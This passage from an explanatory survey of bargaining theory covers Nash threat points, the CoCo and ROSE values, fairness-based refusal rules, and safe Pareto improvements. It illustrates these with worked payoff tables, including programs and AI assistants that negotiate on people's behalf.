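| Row leaves | 0 | −1 |
| Row attacks | 6 | 5 |

Whatever the other party threatens, Row makes the difference larger by threatening to attack, and Column makes it smaller by doing the same. Both therefore threaten to attack, and the difference is 5. With 10 to divide, Row gets 7.5 and Column gets 2.5.

Attacking would still lower Row's payoff by 2, but it would lower Column's by 8. The threat adds half the difference, 3, to Row's share. In general, a threat that would lower the threatener's payoff by *c* and the other party's by *h* adds (*h* − *c*)/2 to the threatener's share, so a threat is worth making if it would hurt the other party more than the threatener.

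Column's 2.5 is less than the 3 it would get if both parties left. The agreement is individually rational only when compared with (−1, −6), the result of carrying out both threats. That comparison is right only if the parties would attack after failed talks, even though both would prefer to cancel the attacks and take 3 each. Nash's model therefore requires that the parties can make commitments to their threats that hold even when both want to undo them.

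### Reputation in place of commitment

Abreu and Pearce reach the same payoffs without assuming that parties can bind themselves to threats. In their model, two parties play a game in every period until they agree. Either can accept the other's standing offer at any time, which creates an enforceable contract. If both parties are certain to be rational, a wide range of efficient divisions can be equilibrium outcomes. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance of stubborn types, which rational parties imitate as in Abreu and Gul's model. Here each type has a fixed plan for how it acts during the talks as well as what it demands.

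They show that a party can guarantee itself almost its payoff from Nash's model by demanding that payoff in every period, accepting nothing less, and carrying out its Nash threat while it waits. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, both parties' payoffs approach those in Nash's model.

Row would thus demand 7.5 and attack in every period. Suppose Column also attacks and holds out for 5. Column could end the fight by accepting 2.5, which is 8.5 more than the −6 it gets while fighting. Row could end it by accepting 5, which is 6 more than its −1. Column loses more by waiting, so it will keep waiting only if it thinks Row is fairly likely to give in soon. When Row doesn't give in, Column quickly becomes convinced that Row is one of the stubborn types. Row takes longer to become convinced that Column is, so if real stubbornness is rare on both sides, Column almost certainly gives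 in at the start. If neither party attacked during the talks, however, Column would earn 3 while it waited and would never accept 2.5.

This makes Nash's prediction more plausible for long disputes, such as trade wars, in which each side can harm the other while they negotiate. It is less helpful for a single threat that a party would carry out only after the talks end. The model also assumes that stubborn types announce their plans truthfully and that each party can observe what the other does. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop a suggestion about choosing among equilibria that Nash made but did not pursue, and apply similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's original model.

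### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach Nash's result in a different way. They split every two-party game with side payments into a cooperative part, in which both parties receive half the sum of their payoffs, and a competitive part, in which each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive, adds the best result in the cooperative part to the value of the zero-sum game in the competitive part. For Row and Column, the cooperative part gives 5 each and the competitive part gives 2.5 in Row's favour, so Row receives 7.5 and Column 2.5, as in Nash's solution. Kalai and Kalai point out that the earlier solutions by Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all give the same result in games of this kind.

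In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1 dollar. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First vendor at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

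Acting separately, both vendors choose the beach and earn 400 dollars in total. They could earn 680 if the second vendor went to the airport, which would be 340 each if split equally. In the competitive part, both again choose the beach, where the first vendor earns 200 more than the second. Half of that difference gives the first vendor an advantage of 100. The value is therefore 340 + 100 = 440 dollars for the first vendor and 340 − 100 = 240 for the second, which they can achieve if the second vendor goes to the airport and the first pays it 160. In this game the best threats are also what the vendors would do without an agreement, so neither has to threaten something it wouldn't want to carry out.

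The value is the only solution that meets five conditions. The solution must be efficient, and a party whose payoff is higher than the other's in every cell of the table must end up with more. Adding a constant to a party's payoffs must add the same constant to its value. Adding an action equivalent to a lottery over existing actions must not change the value, and gaining an action must never make a party worse off. Kalai and Kalai defend the last condition for arbitrators, who have good reason not to punish parties for revealing more options. They say the value applies only when the parties can make binding agreements and side payments and are risk-neutral. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a formula for the corresponding value with any number of parties.

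Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022) that parties who expect to divide their gains by the CoCo value have a reason to invent worse ways of hurting each other. For example, a party that acquires an action it doesn't care about, but that the other would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, can demand 500 dollars for not using it. The parties may waste a lot of effort preparing such threats even if they never carry them out.

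Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that gaining an action never makes a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, the other driver should swerve. If that car then gains a steering wheel, the other driver can reasonably ask its driver to swerve some of the time, so the new option leaves the first driver worse off. The argument for the CoCo value starts from a similar case, in which one party can take only its most damaging action and the other should make concessions to it. The argument then adds the missing actions, on the assumption that they can't reduce what the first party gets. But someone might sensibly make concessions to a party that had no choice except to do harm and still refuse them to a party that chose to threaten harm.

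### Threat advantage and the starting point

An arbitrator can work out the parties' best threats and impose the resulting division, so the parties don't need to be able to commit to their threats. But this requires a justification for giving a party a larger share because it can do more harm.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite faced this question in the 1950s with an example about two musicians in adjoining flats. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano. Each most wants to play alone, but Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke would rather have silence. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew about three fifths of the evenings. Nash's model can give a similar answer. Suppose each man values an evening of playing alone at 10 and an evening of listening to the other at 3. Matthew values an evening when both play at 2 and a silent one at 0, while Luke values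 them at 0 and 2. Each man's best threat is then to play every evening, and Matthew gets 64 percent of the evenings.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a division based on threat advantage is not a conception of justice. Matthew, for example, gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less. In Rawls's view, such calculations lack a morally acceptable starting point, and bargaining theory can't supply one by taking the parties' preferences and circumstances as given. This objection does not affect Nash's model as a prediction, because Luke may well give up evenings to a neighbour who can outlast him, whether or not that is fair.

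David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, proposed such a starting point. Before bargaining begins, no party may make another worse off than it would have been without any interaction, unless it must do so to avoid becoming worse off itself. This rule lets Ana keep the 40 she earns from her own work. It excludes Row's attack, which would harm Column without protecting Row. The starting point is then (3, 3), which leads to the equal division, (5, 5).

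The excluded power may still affect whether a party agrees to bargain on these terms. Suppose Row could get 6 by attacking and leave Column with nothing, whatever Column did. Gauthier's starting point would still be (3, 3) and the division (5, 5), but Row would do better by attacking. The division would be fair by Gauthier's standard but not individually rational for Row.

Gauthier answers that people who accept the rule will refuse to cooperate with anyone who breaks it. This works in the original game, where Row gets at most 3 without Column's cooperation and 5 with it. It fails when Row can take 6 by force, because Row then loses nothing by being excluded. Gauthier's rule can therefore restrain parties that need each other, but not a party strong enough to do without the other's consent.

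Diffractor reaches the same starting point for Row and Column by considering credibility. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the parties fall back on an equilibrium if talks fail, so that neither relies on an action it would regret carrying out. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties may coordinate using a shared random signal such as a coin toss. The only equilibrium for Row and Column, correlated or not, is for both to leave, so they again divide the 10 equally. Matthew and Luke have several equilibria. In one, Matthew plays every evening while Luke stays silent, and in another, Luke plays while Matthew stays silent. Both are already efficient, so choosing either as the fallback would settle the whole dispute.

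In the comments, one reader replies that a driver in Chicken can decide in advance to go straight if bargaining fails, because this policy gets the other driver to give way. On that view, harsh threats are not absurd for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The reader also suggests basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks break down, but notes that nobody observes this when the parties reach agreement.

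### The ROSE value when one party can only pay

Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In the simplest case, one party chooses an action and the other can only offer money. Suppose Henry owns a field beside Grace's hotel and is deciding how to use it. Both value money in proportion to its amount.

| Henry's use of the field | Grace's payoff | Henry's payoff | Total |
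|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Orchard | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Bonfires | −60 | 20 | −40 |

The orchard gives the highest total, and the methods differ on how much Grace should pay Henry to plant it. Under the CoCo value, Henry threatens to light bonfires, and Grace pays him 55, so he gets 85 and she gets 5. If they instead start from the workshop, which Henry would choose on his own, and split the surplus equally, she pays 30 and he gets 60. Under the ROSE value, Grace pays only 10, or perhaps a penny more. Henry gets 40, the most he could earn by himself, and Grace gets 50.

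Diffractor rejects the equal split from the workshop because tiny changes in Henry's preferences could have large effects. Suppose Henry could also keep bees, which would be worth 45 to Grace and 39.99 to him. The workshop would still be his favourite, and the equal split would give him 60. If bees were worth two cents more to him, they would become his favourite, and the equal split would give him only about 42.50. Under the ROSE value, his payoff would rise from 40 to 40.01.

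In this simple case, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions. The outcome is efficient, and both parties get at least their security levels. Adding a duplicate action doesn't change the outcome, and neither does adding a power to destroy payoffs without loss to the party using it. Gaining an action never makes Henry worse off.

The proof begins with a reduced game, in which Henry can either plant the orchard or press an imaginary button that gives Grace 50 and him 40. Henry can guarantee himself 40, Grace is sure of at least 50, and the total can't exceed 90, so the solution must be (50, 40). In the next step, Henry can also destroy any amount of either party's payoff, which by assumption doesn't change the solution. Adding the workshop and the bonfires doesn't change it either, because Henry could already produce their payoffs by pressing the button and destroying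 the excess. The last step removes the button and the power to destroy. Henry can't gain from losing options, so he gets at most 40. He can still get 40 from the workshop, so he gets exactly 40, and efficiency gives Grace the other 50.

The proof shows what follows from ignoring destructive powers, but it doesn't show that Henry would ignore his. The result may also seem too harsh on him. For example, if a baker has already baked a loaf that only one customer wants, and would otherwise throw it away, he would get a penny for it. One reply is that the customer should promise in advance to cover the cost of the ingredients, since the baker would otherwise bake nothing.

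The ROSE value doesn't settle the dispute over defaults either. It removes the reward for harm that Henry would do only as leverage, but it still rewards him for forgoing harm that would profit him. Grace has to compensate Henry for giving up the workshop whether or not he had a right to run one there. If Henry were a thief who could gain 40 by robbing the hotel, the same calculation would give him 40 for staying away.

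### When both parties can act

Diffractor imagines a coin toss to decide which of two active parties has the initiative. That party commits to an action and pays the other just enough to make it respond in the way that maximises their total payoff. The most the first party can keep is its extractable surplus. For a given action, this is the largest total the pair can reach after that action, minus the most the other party could get by responding in its own interest. The other party then proposes the best joint plan overall, guarantees the first party its extractable surplus, and keeps the rest.

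Let *S*_A and *S*_B be the largest extractable surpluses of the two parties, and let *M* again be the most they can earn together. The first party gets *S*_A if it wins the toss and *M* − *S*_B if it loses. Its ROSE value is the average,

*M*/2 + (*S*_A − *S*_B)/2,

and the other party gets *M*/2 − (*S*_A − *S*_B)/2. The formula has the same form as the CoCo value, with extractable surplus in place of the difference in payoffs.

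In the hot-dog example, if the first vendor has the initiative, it commits to the beach. The second could earn 100 dollars there or 80 at the airport, so the first pays it 20 to go to the airport and keeps 580. If the second vendor has the initiative, it also commits to the beach. The first could earn 300 there or 240 at the airport, so the second can pay it 60 to go to the airport and keep 140. The first vendor then proposes that they switch places, guarantees the second its 140, and keeps the other 540 of the 680 they can earn together. Averaging the two cases gives the first vendor 560 dollars and the second 120.

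The CoCo value was 440 and 240. The second vendor does much worse under the ROSE value, although its threat to stay at the beach was credible. By staying, it costs the first vendor 300 dollars, and it would lose only 20 by leaving. It receives a large payment under the CoCo value because it can cause that loss, whereas the ROSE value depends on what each vendor would need to change its behaviour. So the ROSE value does more than remove spiteful threats, and someone who thinks the vendors should share the gain from cooperating equally has a reason to reject it.

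A costless power to destroy has no effect on the formula. If the first vendor could burn 1,000 dollars of the second's money, whatever the second did, burning it would lower both the pair's best total and the second's best payoff by 1,000. The difference would stay the same, so the first vendor could not extract any more.

### ROSE points

Diffractor also applied the idea to bargaining problems in which money may not be available. Each party has a best acceptable outcome, which gives it the most utility without leaving the other below its disagreement payoff. At a ROSE point, both parties give up equal amounts of utility from their best acceptable outcomes, measured at the rate at which they can exchange utility along the frontier at that point.

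For the original Ana and Ben, who earn 40 and 10 alone, the best acceptable payoffs are 90 for Ana and 60 for Ben. At (65, 35), each has conceded 25, so the ROSE point is the same as Nash's solution. In the square-root example, the rate of exchange varies. If *u* is Ben's utility, he has *u*² dollars, and giving him one more unit of utility costs Ana about 2*u* dollars. Ana's best payoff is 100 and Ben's is 10. Ana concedes *u*² dollars and Ben concedes 10 − *u* units, so the condition is

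*u*² = 2*u*(10 − *u*).

This gives *u* = 6.67. Ben gets 44.4 dollars and Ana gets 55.6.

If Ana could make a breakdown so unpleasant for Ben that his disagreement payoff fell from 0 to −5, Nash's solution would increase her share from 66.7 to 81.1 dollars. The ROSE point would not move, because Ana could already ask for all 100 dollars when Ben's payoff was 0, and she can't ask for more. Her own disagreement payoff does affect the ROSE point. If she could get 40 dollars without a deal, Ben could ask for no more than 60 dollars, and her share would rise to 73.3.

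| Rule | Ana's dollars if both get 0 without a deal | If Ben gets −5 instead | If Ana gets 40 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 81.1 | 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 69.9 | 77.1 |
| ROSE | 55.6 | 55.6 | 73.3 |

A party's disagreement payoff therefore limits what the other party can demand. Threatening harm can still help a party, but only by removing such a limit. If Ben had an alternative worth 3 units of utility, Ana could ask for at most 91 dollars and would get 49.7. She could raise her share to 55.6 by threatening to destroy his alternative, but a worse threat would gain her nothing more.

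Every ROSE point is at least as good for both parties as letting a fair coin decide who gets their best acceptable outcome. Diffractor calls the expected result of this coin toss the random-dictator point. The proof starts with the line that touches the frontier at a ROSE point and has the slope used to compare the concessions. Because the concessions are equal, the ROSE point lies halfway between the points where this line reaches Ana's best payoff and Ben's best payoff. The convex feasible set never rises above this line, so each of those points is at least as good for both parties as the corresponding best outcome. The ROSE point is therefore at least as good for both parties as the average of the two best outcomes, which is the random-dictator point.

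In the square-root example, the coin toss gives Ana an expected 50 dollars and Ben an expected utility of 5, while the ROSE point gives them 55.6 and 6.67. Nash's solution gives Ben 5.77 when his disagreement payoff is 0 but only 4.34 when it is −5, so under Ana's threat he would prefer the coin toss. The toss also gives neither of them a reason to misrepresent their favorite outcome, which makes it a useful check on a proposed agreement, even for people who don't accept the rest of the theory.

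### Several solutions, and threats that still pay

A bargaining problem can have more than one ROSE point. Erin and Frank's original problem has three: the compromise worth 75 to each, and the points (50, 83.3) and (83.3, 50), which they can reach with lotteries. At (50, 83.3), Erin concedes 50 and Frank concedes 16.7, but on that part of the frontier 3 units of her utility exchange for 1 of his. She does no better there than with the coin toss, so she has reason to insist on a different one.

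Diffractor suggests that the parties then guarantee each other the lowest payoff that either would get at any ROSE point, and bargain over which of these points to choose. For Erin and Frank, that guarantee is 50 each. The new problem also has three ROSE points, but the lowest payoff is now 66.7. After another round it is 72.2, and further rounds bring all three points closer to (75, 75). Diffractor expects repeated bargaining to narrow the disagreement quickly in general, but has not proved it.

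Some threats also still benefit the party making them. The power to destroy affects the outcome unless a party can use it equally against everything the other might do. With a conditional threat, a party punishes some responses and spares others. If Row says "accept my terms or I'll attack", the best Column can get by refusing is −5, so Row can ask for the entire 10. If Column makes the same threat, the best Row can get by refusing is 1, so Column can ask for 9. If they then concede equally, Row gets 5.5 and Column gets 4.5. Without threats, each could ask for 7 and would get 5.

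The threats gain Row an extra 0.5, compared with 2.5 in Nash's model, and Row would gain nothing more by making the attack more destructive to Column. Diffractor says a conditional threat is rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets out of it, regardless of how much it would hurt the other party. If both parties became expert at such threats, each would get everything it wanted when it had the initiative, and the result would approach the random-dictator point. Diffractor therefore calls the ROSE value threat-resistant rather than threat-proof. In a later comment, Diffractor reported a different candidate that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

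## When the parties insist on different efficient outcomes

Two parties can each insist on an efficient outcome that both prefer to no deal and still end up with nothing. In the square-root example, where neither Ana nor Ben gets anything without a deal, Ana could insist on Nash's solution, which gives her 66.7 of the 100 dollars, and Ben on the ROSE point, which gives him 44.4. Their demands add up to 111 dollars, so they cannot both be met.

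Nash's 1953 paper on threats also models this problem, in what is now called the Nash demand game. The parties state their demands at the same time. Each party gets what it asked for if the demands are compatible, and its disagreement payoff otherwise. Every efficient split is an equilibrium, because a party that expects the other to ask for 44.4 dollars can do no better than to ask for the remaining 55.6. If the parties expect different equilibria, their demands may be incompatible.

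Suppose Ana can demand 66.7 or 55.6 dollars, and Ben 44.4 or 33.3. The lower demands are safe. Ana expects more from the higher demand if she thinks there is more than an 83 percent chance that Ben will ask for only 33.3. Ben is risk-averse, so he needs to be 87 percent sure that Ana will ask for only 55.6. If both are this confident, both make the higher demand and get nothing, although each chose sensibly given what they believed about the other.

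### The scheduling game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that parties can make incompatible demands even when each party's strategy can depend on the other's. In the paper's scheduling game, two people, here called Iris and Jonas, leave it to AI assistants to arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot. Iris's payoffs are listed first.

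| | Jonas: Slot 1 | Jonas: Slot 2 | Jonas: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris: Slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Iris: Slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Iris: Slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code before choosing. Suppose Iris thinks that Jonas's program will probably ask for Slot 2 but give way to a program whose code is "always Slot 1". Her best choice is then to submit that program. If Jonas makes the same guess about her, he submits "always Slot 2", and they never meet. This can happen even if neither is very confident. Iris gets 1 if she gives way, 3 if she holds out and Jonas gives way, and 0 if they don't meet. So if the only other possibility is that his program never gives way, she should hold out whenever she thinks the chance that it will give way is above one third.

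Programs that read each other's code do solve a different problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In 1984 Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both parties submit it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. But this requires the parties to already have the same outcome in mind, and Iris and Jonas do not.

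Offering a compromise may not help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider an agreement between the two drivers in Chicken to decide at random who swerves. A driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would do worse by agreeing. Even a driver who doesn't expect this has a reason to claim to, because the claim supports the demand that the other swerve.

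The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems describes two systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, without knowing that the other has done the same. Each could have promised to lower its demand if the two clashed, but others can safely make high demands of a party they know will back down.

### Refusing an efficient outcome

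A party that always gives way avoids clashes, but others can then take nearly all the gains. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should therefore refuse some efficient outcomes that give it more than its disagreement payoff. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents that know each other's source code. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0.

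If both players defect in all four rounds, the payoffs are (8, 8), and if both cooperate in all four, they are (12, 12). Suppose the opponent will cooperate in three rounds, but only if the agent cooperates in all four. The resulting outcome, (9, 14), is efficient and gives the agent 1 more than mutual defection. Yudkowsky would refuse it. Others have no reason to offer an agent (12, 12) if they can see that it accepts (9, 14), but if they can see that it refuses, they have to choose between (12, 12) and (8, 8).

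This refusal is not credible by the earlier test, because once the opponent has settled on (9, 14), refusing lowers the agent's payoff by 1. It works only if the opponent can see the agent's policy before making an offer and the agent then sticks to the policy. A program can meet both conditions if the opponent can read its source code, but a person would need a contract or a reputation.

Yudkowsky assumes some rule has already identified (12, 12) as fair, and asks what the agent should do if its opponent honestly thinks (11, 13) is fair. If both insist, both get 8. If the agent gives in, it rewards others for adjusting their ideas of fairness in their own favour. But the agent can safely accept an outcome such as (10, 11). The opponent then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to (12, 12), so it has gained nothing by disagreeing. The opponent can safely accept this outcome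 too, because the agent gets less than the 11 it would have had at (11, 13).

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair terms only if the other side also does worse than at the fair point. A party can apply it by preparing a list of outcomes, each worse for both parties than the one before, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). If both parties work down such lists, they should reach an outcome they both accept unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness. The outcomes must leave the other party worse off even after it uses its alternatives. Selling a buyer half the usual quantity at an unfairly low price does not penalize the buyer if another seller will supply the other half on the same terms.

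When the only possible answers are yes and no, a party can refuse at random. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game thinks that 50 out of 100 is fair, but the proposer offers 40 and would keep 60. Yudkowsky's answer, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates for a 6:4 split, is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 50 a fair offer would have brought, and the responder expects about 33. If the proposer would keep an amount *x* above 50, the responder accepts with a probability just below 50/*x*. For example, the responder would accept an offer of 20 slightly less than 62.5 percent of the time.

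A reference article on the *ultimatum game* explains that the responder shouldn't refuse every offer below 50, because two parties whose ideas of fairness differed by a penny would then get nothing. But the responder may need to refuse more often than the formula suggests if other responders accept low offers more readily. Suppose it accepts an offer of 30 with 70 percent probability, so that a proposer who offers 30 gets 49 on average. If more than one in fourteen responders would accept that offer 90 percent of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering 30 than 50.

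### Letting each side decide what the other gets

Refusing at random wastes part of the gains. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post calculated that the agent could accept (11, 13) with 80 percent probability and otherwise fall back to (8, 8). The agent would then expect 10.4 and its opponent 12, which is what the opponent would get by agreeing to (12, 12).

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the discussion, proposed that each party instead get what the other considers fair for it. The agent would get 11 and its opponent 12, which is better for the agent and no worse for the opponent. Neither could gain by exaggerating its own fair share, because its opinion would affect only what the other received. The result is still inefficient, but some waste may be unavoidable. The article on the *ultimatum game* reports an earlier proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always be efficient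 and never give parties an incentive to lie about their utility functions.

Another commenter objected that Armstrong's rule leaves each party indifferent to what the other gets. The opponent receives 12 whether it considers (11, 13) or (9, 14) fair, so the agent's payoff depends on the opponent's goodwill, and a slightly spiteful opponent would choose (9, 14). A party could also threaten to lower its opinion of what the other deserves, since doing so would not reduce its own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, claiming a larger share reduces a party's own payoff at least slightly.

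An example in *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 formal treatment of Yudkowsky's idea, shows how much such a penalty lowers the parties' payoffs. Two parties play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other's fall 0.1 further below 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give each 0.8, so the penalty lowers each party's payoff by only about 0.03, while their disagreement about fairness lowers it by 0.2.

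These rules discourage unfair demands only if the other party takes them into account. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 essay, points out that a party may choose its demand without regard to the other's rule because it doesn't want others to influence it. The essay also explains why a party might refuse to work down a list of worse outcomes. If Ben expects Ana to give way in a straight contest, he may fear that a procedure that makes clashes less damaging will encourage her to ask for more. He would then opt out, unless she could show him that her demand would have been the same with or without the procedure.

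### Making a clash less costly

A different approach leaves the parties' demands alone and reduces the damage when those demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers people who have representatives play a game for them and who can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. These people may be able to make a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves nobody worse off than under the old instructions, however the representatives would have played. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The parties don't have to agree on what division would be fair.

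Sauerberg and Oesterheld work through a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. The first driver's payoffs come first.

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so in ordinary play he would never concede. But conceding produces the largest total, and the drivers can use it if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. They agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will determine these payoffs:

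| | Second writes "dare" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first party writes "dare" and the second party writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, which gives (5, 3). If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5-in-12 chance that both dare in the original game and a 7-in-12 chance that both swerve, which gives each of them −2 on average.

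Every payoff in the second table is half the corresponding payoff in the first, plus 2.5. Only the scale has changed, so each driver should write down whatever he would have done in the original game. No result is worse for either driver than the one it replaces, and the drivers don't have to agree on who would have given way.

This reasoning assumes that people play equivalent games in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption about games without strictly dominated actions. The assumption is plausible for careful players, although some people might write "dare" more readily than they would risk a crash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, Caspar Oesterheld raised another doubt about his own theory. Even if the new arrangement is better than the default, the parties might have reason to choose a third way of playing.

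*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to someone who chooses a game for others to play. Whether Alice and Bob would do better playing Chicken or receiving 5 dollars each depends on how they would play Chicken. But for some pairs of games, one game is better than the other no matter how people would play them.

Rescaling the payoffs can't help Ana and Ben in the demand game. Two of its possible results are efficient splits, one with Ana's higher demand and one with Ben's. Neither split can improve for one party without getting worse for the other, so the payoffs from both must stay the same. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, if rescaling leaves two of a party's payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged, so a clash would still bring Ana and Ben nothing. The method works in the version of Chicken above because conceding, combined with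 a payment, is better for both drivers than any result of ordinary play.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by involving an outsider. Suppose the original Ana and Ben, who earn 40 and 10 alone, agree that if their demands clash they will work together anyway, keep 40 and 10, and give the remaining 50 to an investor. The investor pays them for this right in advance. If the investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a clash, the right is worth 10, so Ana and Ben can each have 5 more whatever happens. Because all their payoffs rise by the same amount, neither has a reason to change their demand. But the investor would want to be sure that the two hadn't already settled in private.

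### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues use a method that can improve a clash while leaving efficient outcomes alone. Each party submits a program with two parts: a default, which contains the party's original strategy, and a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both parties. The program then follows these steps:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play the default against it.
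2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Apply both parties' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the functions give the same result, play this party's part in it. If they don't, play this party's part in the outcome from step 2.

If Iris's default is "always Slot 1" and Jonas's is "always Slot 2", the second step results in a missed meeting. If both functions replace a missed meeting with Slot 3, Iris and Jonas each get 1 instead of nothing. But Iris might prefer a function that replaces a missed meeting with Slot 1, and Jonas one that replaces it with Slot 2. The functions would then give different results, and Iris and Jonas would again fail to meet. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

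In DiGiovanni and colleagues' second algorithm, each program proposes a set of acceptable replacements for the default outcome, and this set can depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, a selection function shared by both programs picks an outcome from the overlap. No other outcome in the overlap can be better for one party without being worse for the other. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands. The parties have no reason to disagree about which selection function to use, because they could get the same results under any of them by changing their sets.

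Iris and Jonas can also use lotteries over the slots, so their efficient outcomes run from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The least either gets from any of these is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). After a missed meeting, Iris's program can propose all the outcomes that give Jonas exactly 1 and her at least 1, which range from Slot 3 to Slot 1. Jonas's program can propose all those that give Iris exactly 1 and him at least 1. The two sets overlap only at (1, 1), so they meet in Slot 3. Each program has included its owner's favourite slot in its proposal, but neither has offered the other party more than that party would get by giving way completely.

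DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given certain beliefs about the other party, each party expects to do at least as well by adding such a set to whatever program it would otherwise have used. If both add the set whenever doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff, each gets at least its payoff at the Pareto meet minimum. If Iris adds her set and Jonas's program accepts none of the new outcomes, the result is the same as before. If it accepts some of them, the overlap gains only outcomes at least as good for both parties as the previous result. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that such an addition doesn't make the selection function pick something worse for either party, so Iris can't do worse by adding her set. The same reasoning applies to Jonas.

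Iris's program should propose Slot 3 only when the result would otherwise leave someone below the Pareto meet minimum. If it always proposed Slot 3, the selection function might choose that slot when Iris could have had something better.

Rabin showed earlier that players who talk before a game are guaranteed the same minimum, assuming they know each other's strategies. This theorem holds even when a party is wrong about what the other will do.

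The argument doesn't extend to outcomes better than the Pareto meet minimum. Suppose Iris's program would also accept a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each of them. If Jonas had been willing to accept Slot 1, which gives him only 1, he would have a reason to remove it from his set and hold out for the toss. Accepting the toss would then lower Iris's payoff from 3 to 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that whenever the parties' interests partly conflict, there are beliefs under which they fail to improve on the Pareto meet minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

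The value of the guarantee depends on how much worse a clash is than giving way. In ordinary Chicken with the payoffs above, a driver gets 1 by giving way and −9 in a crash, so a guarantee of 1 would be very valuable. Carol and Dan get nothing if each insists on a favourite project, but with the guarantee they would be sure of 4 and 1. When Ana and Ben divide 100 dollars, however, the Pareto meet minimum is no better for them than a clash, so the theorem does not protect them from incompatible demands.

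### Whether a fallback invites tougher demands

The theorem's main assumption is that both parties are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A program that doesn't renegotiate must treat a renegotiating program just as it would treat that program's default. And if Iris adds her set, Jonas's program may respond only by accepting some of the new outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this by arguing that her additions never make him better off at her expense, so he has no incentive to respond in a way that hurts her.

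But he might have nothing to lose by doing so. Suppose Jonas's program would have accepted "always Slot 1", for a result of (3, 1). If it detects that Iris's program will fall back to Slot 3, it can insist on Slot 2 instead, for a result of (1, 1). Jonas gets 1 either way, while Iris loses 2. This is the same weakness that the commenter found in Armstrong's rule.

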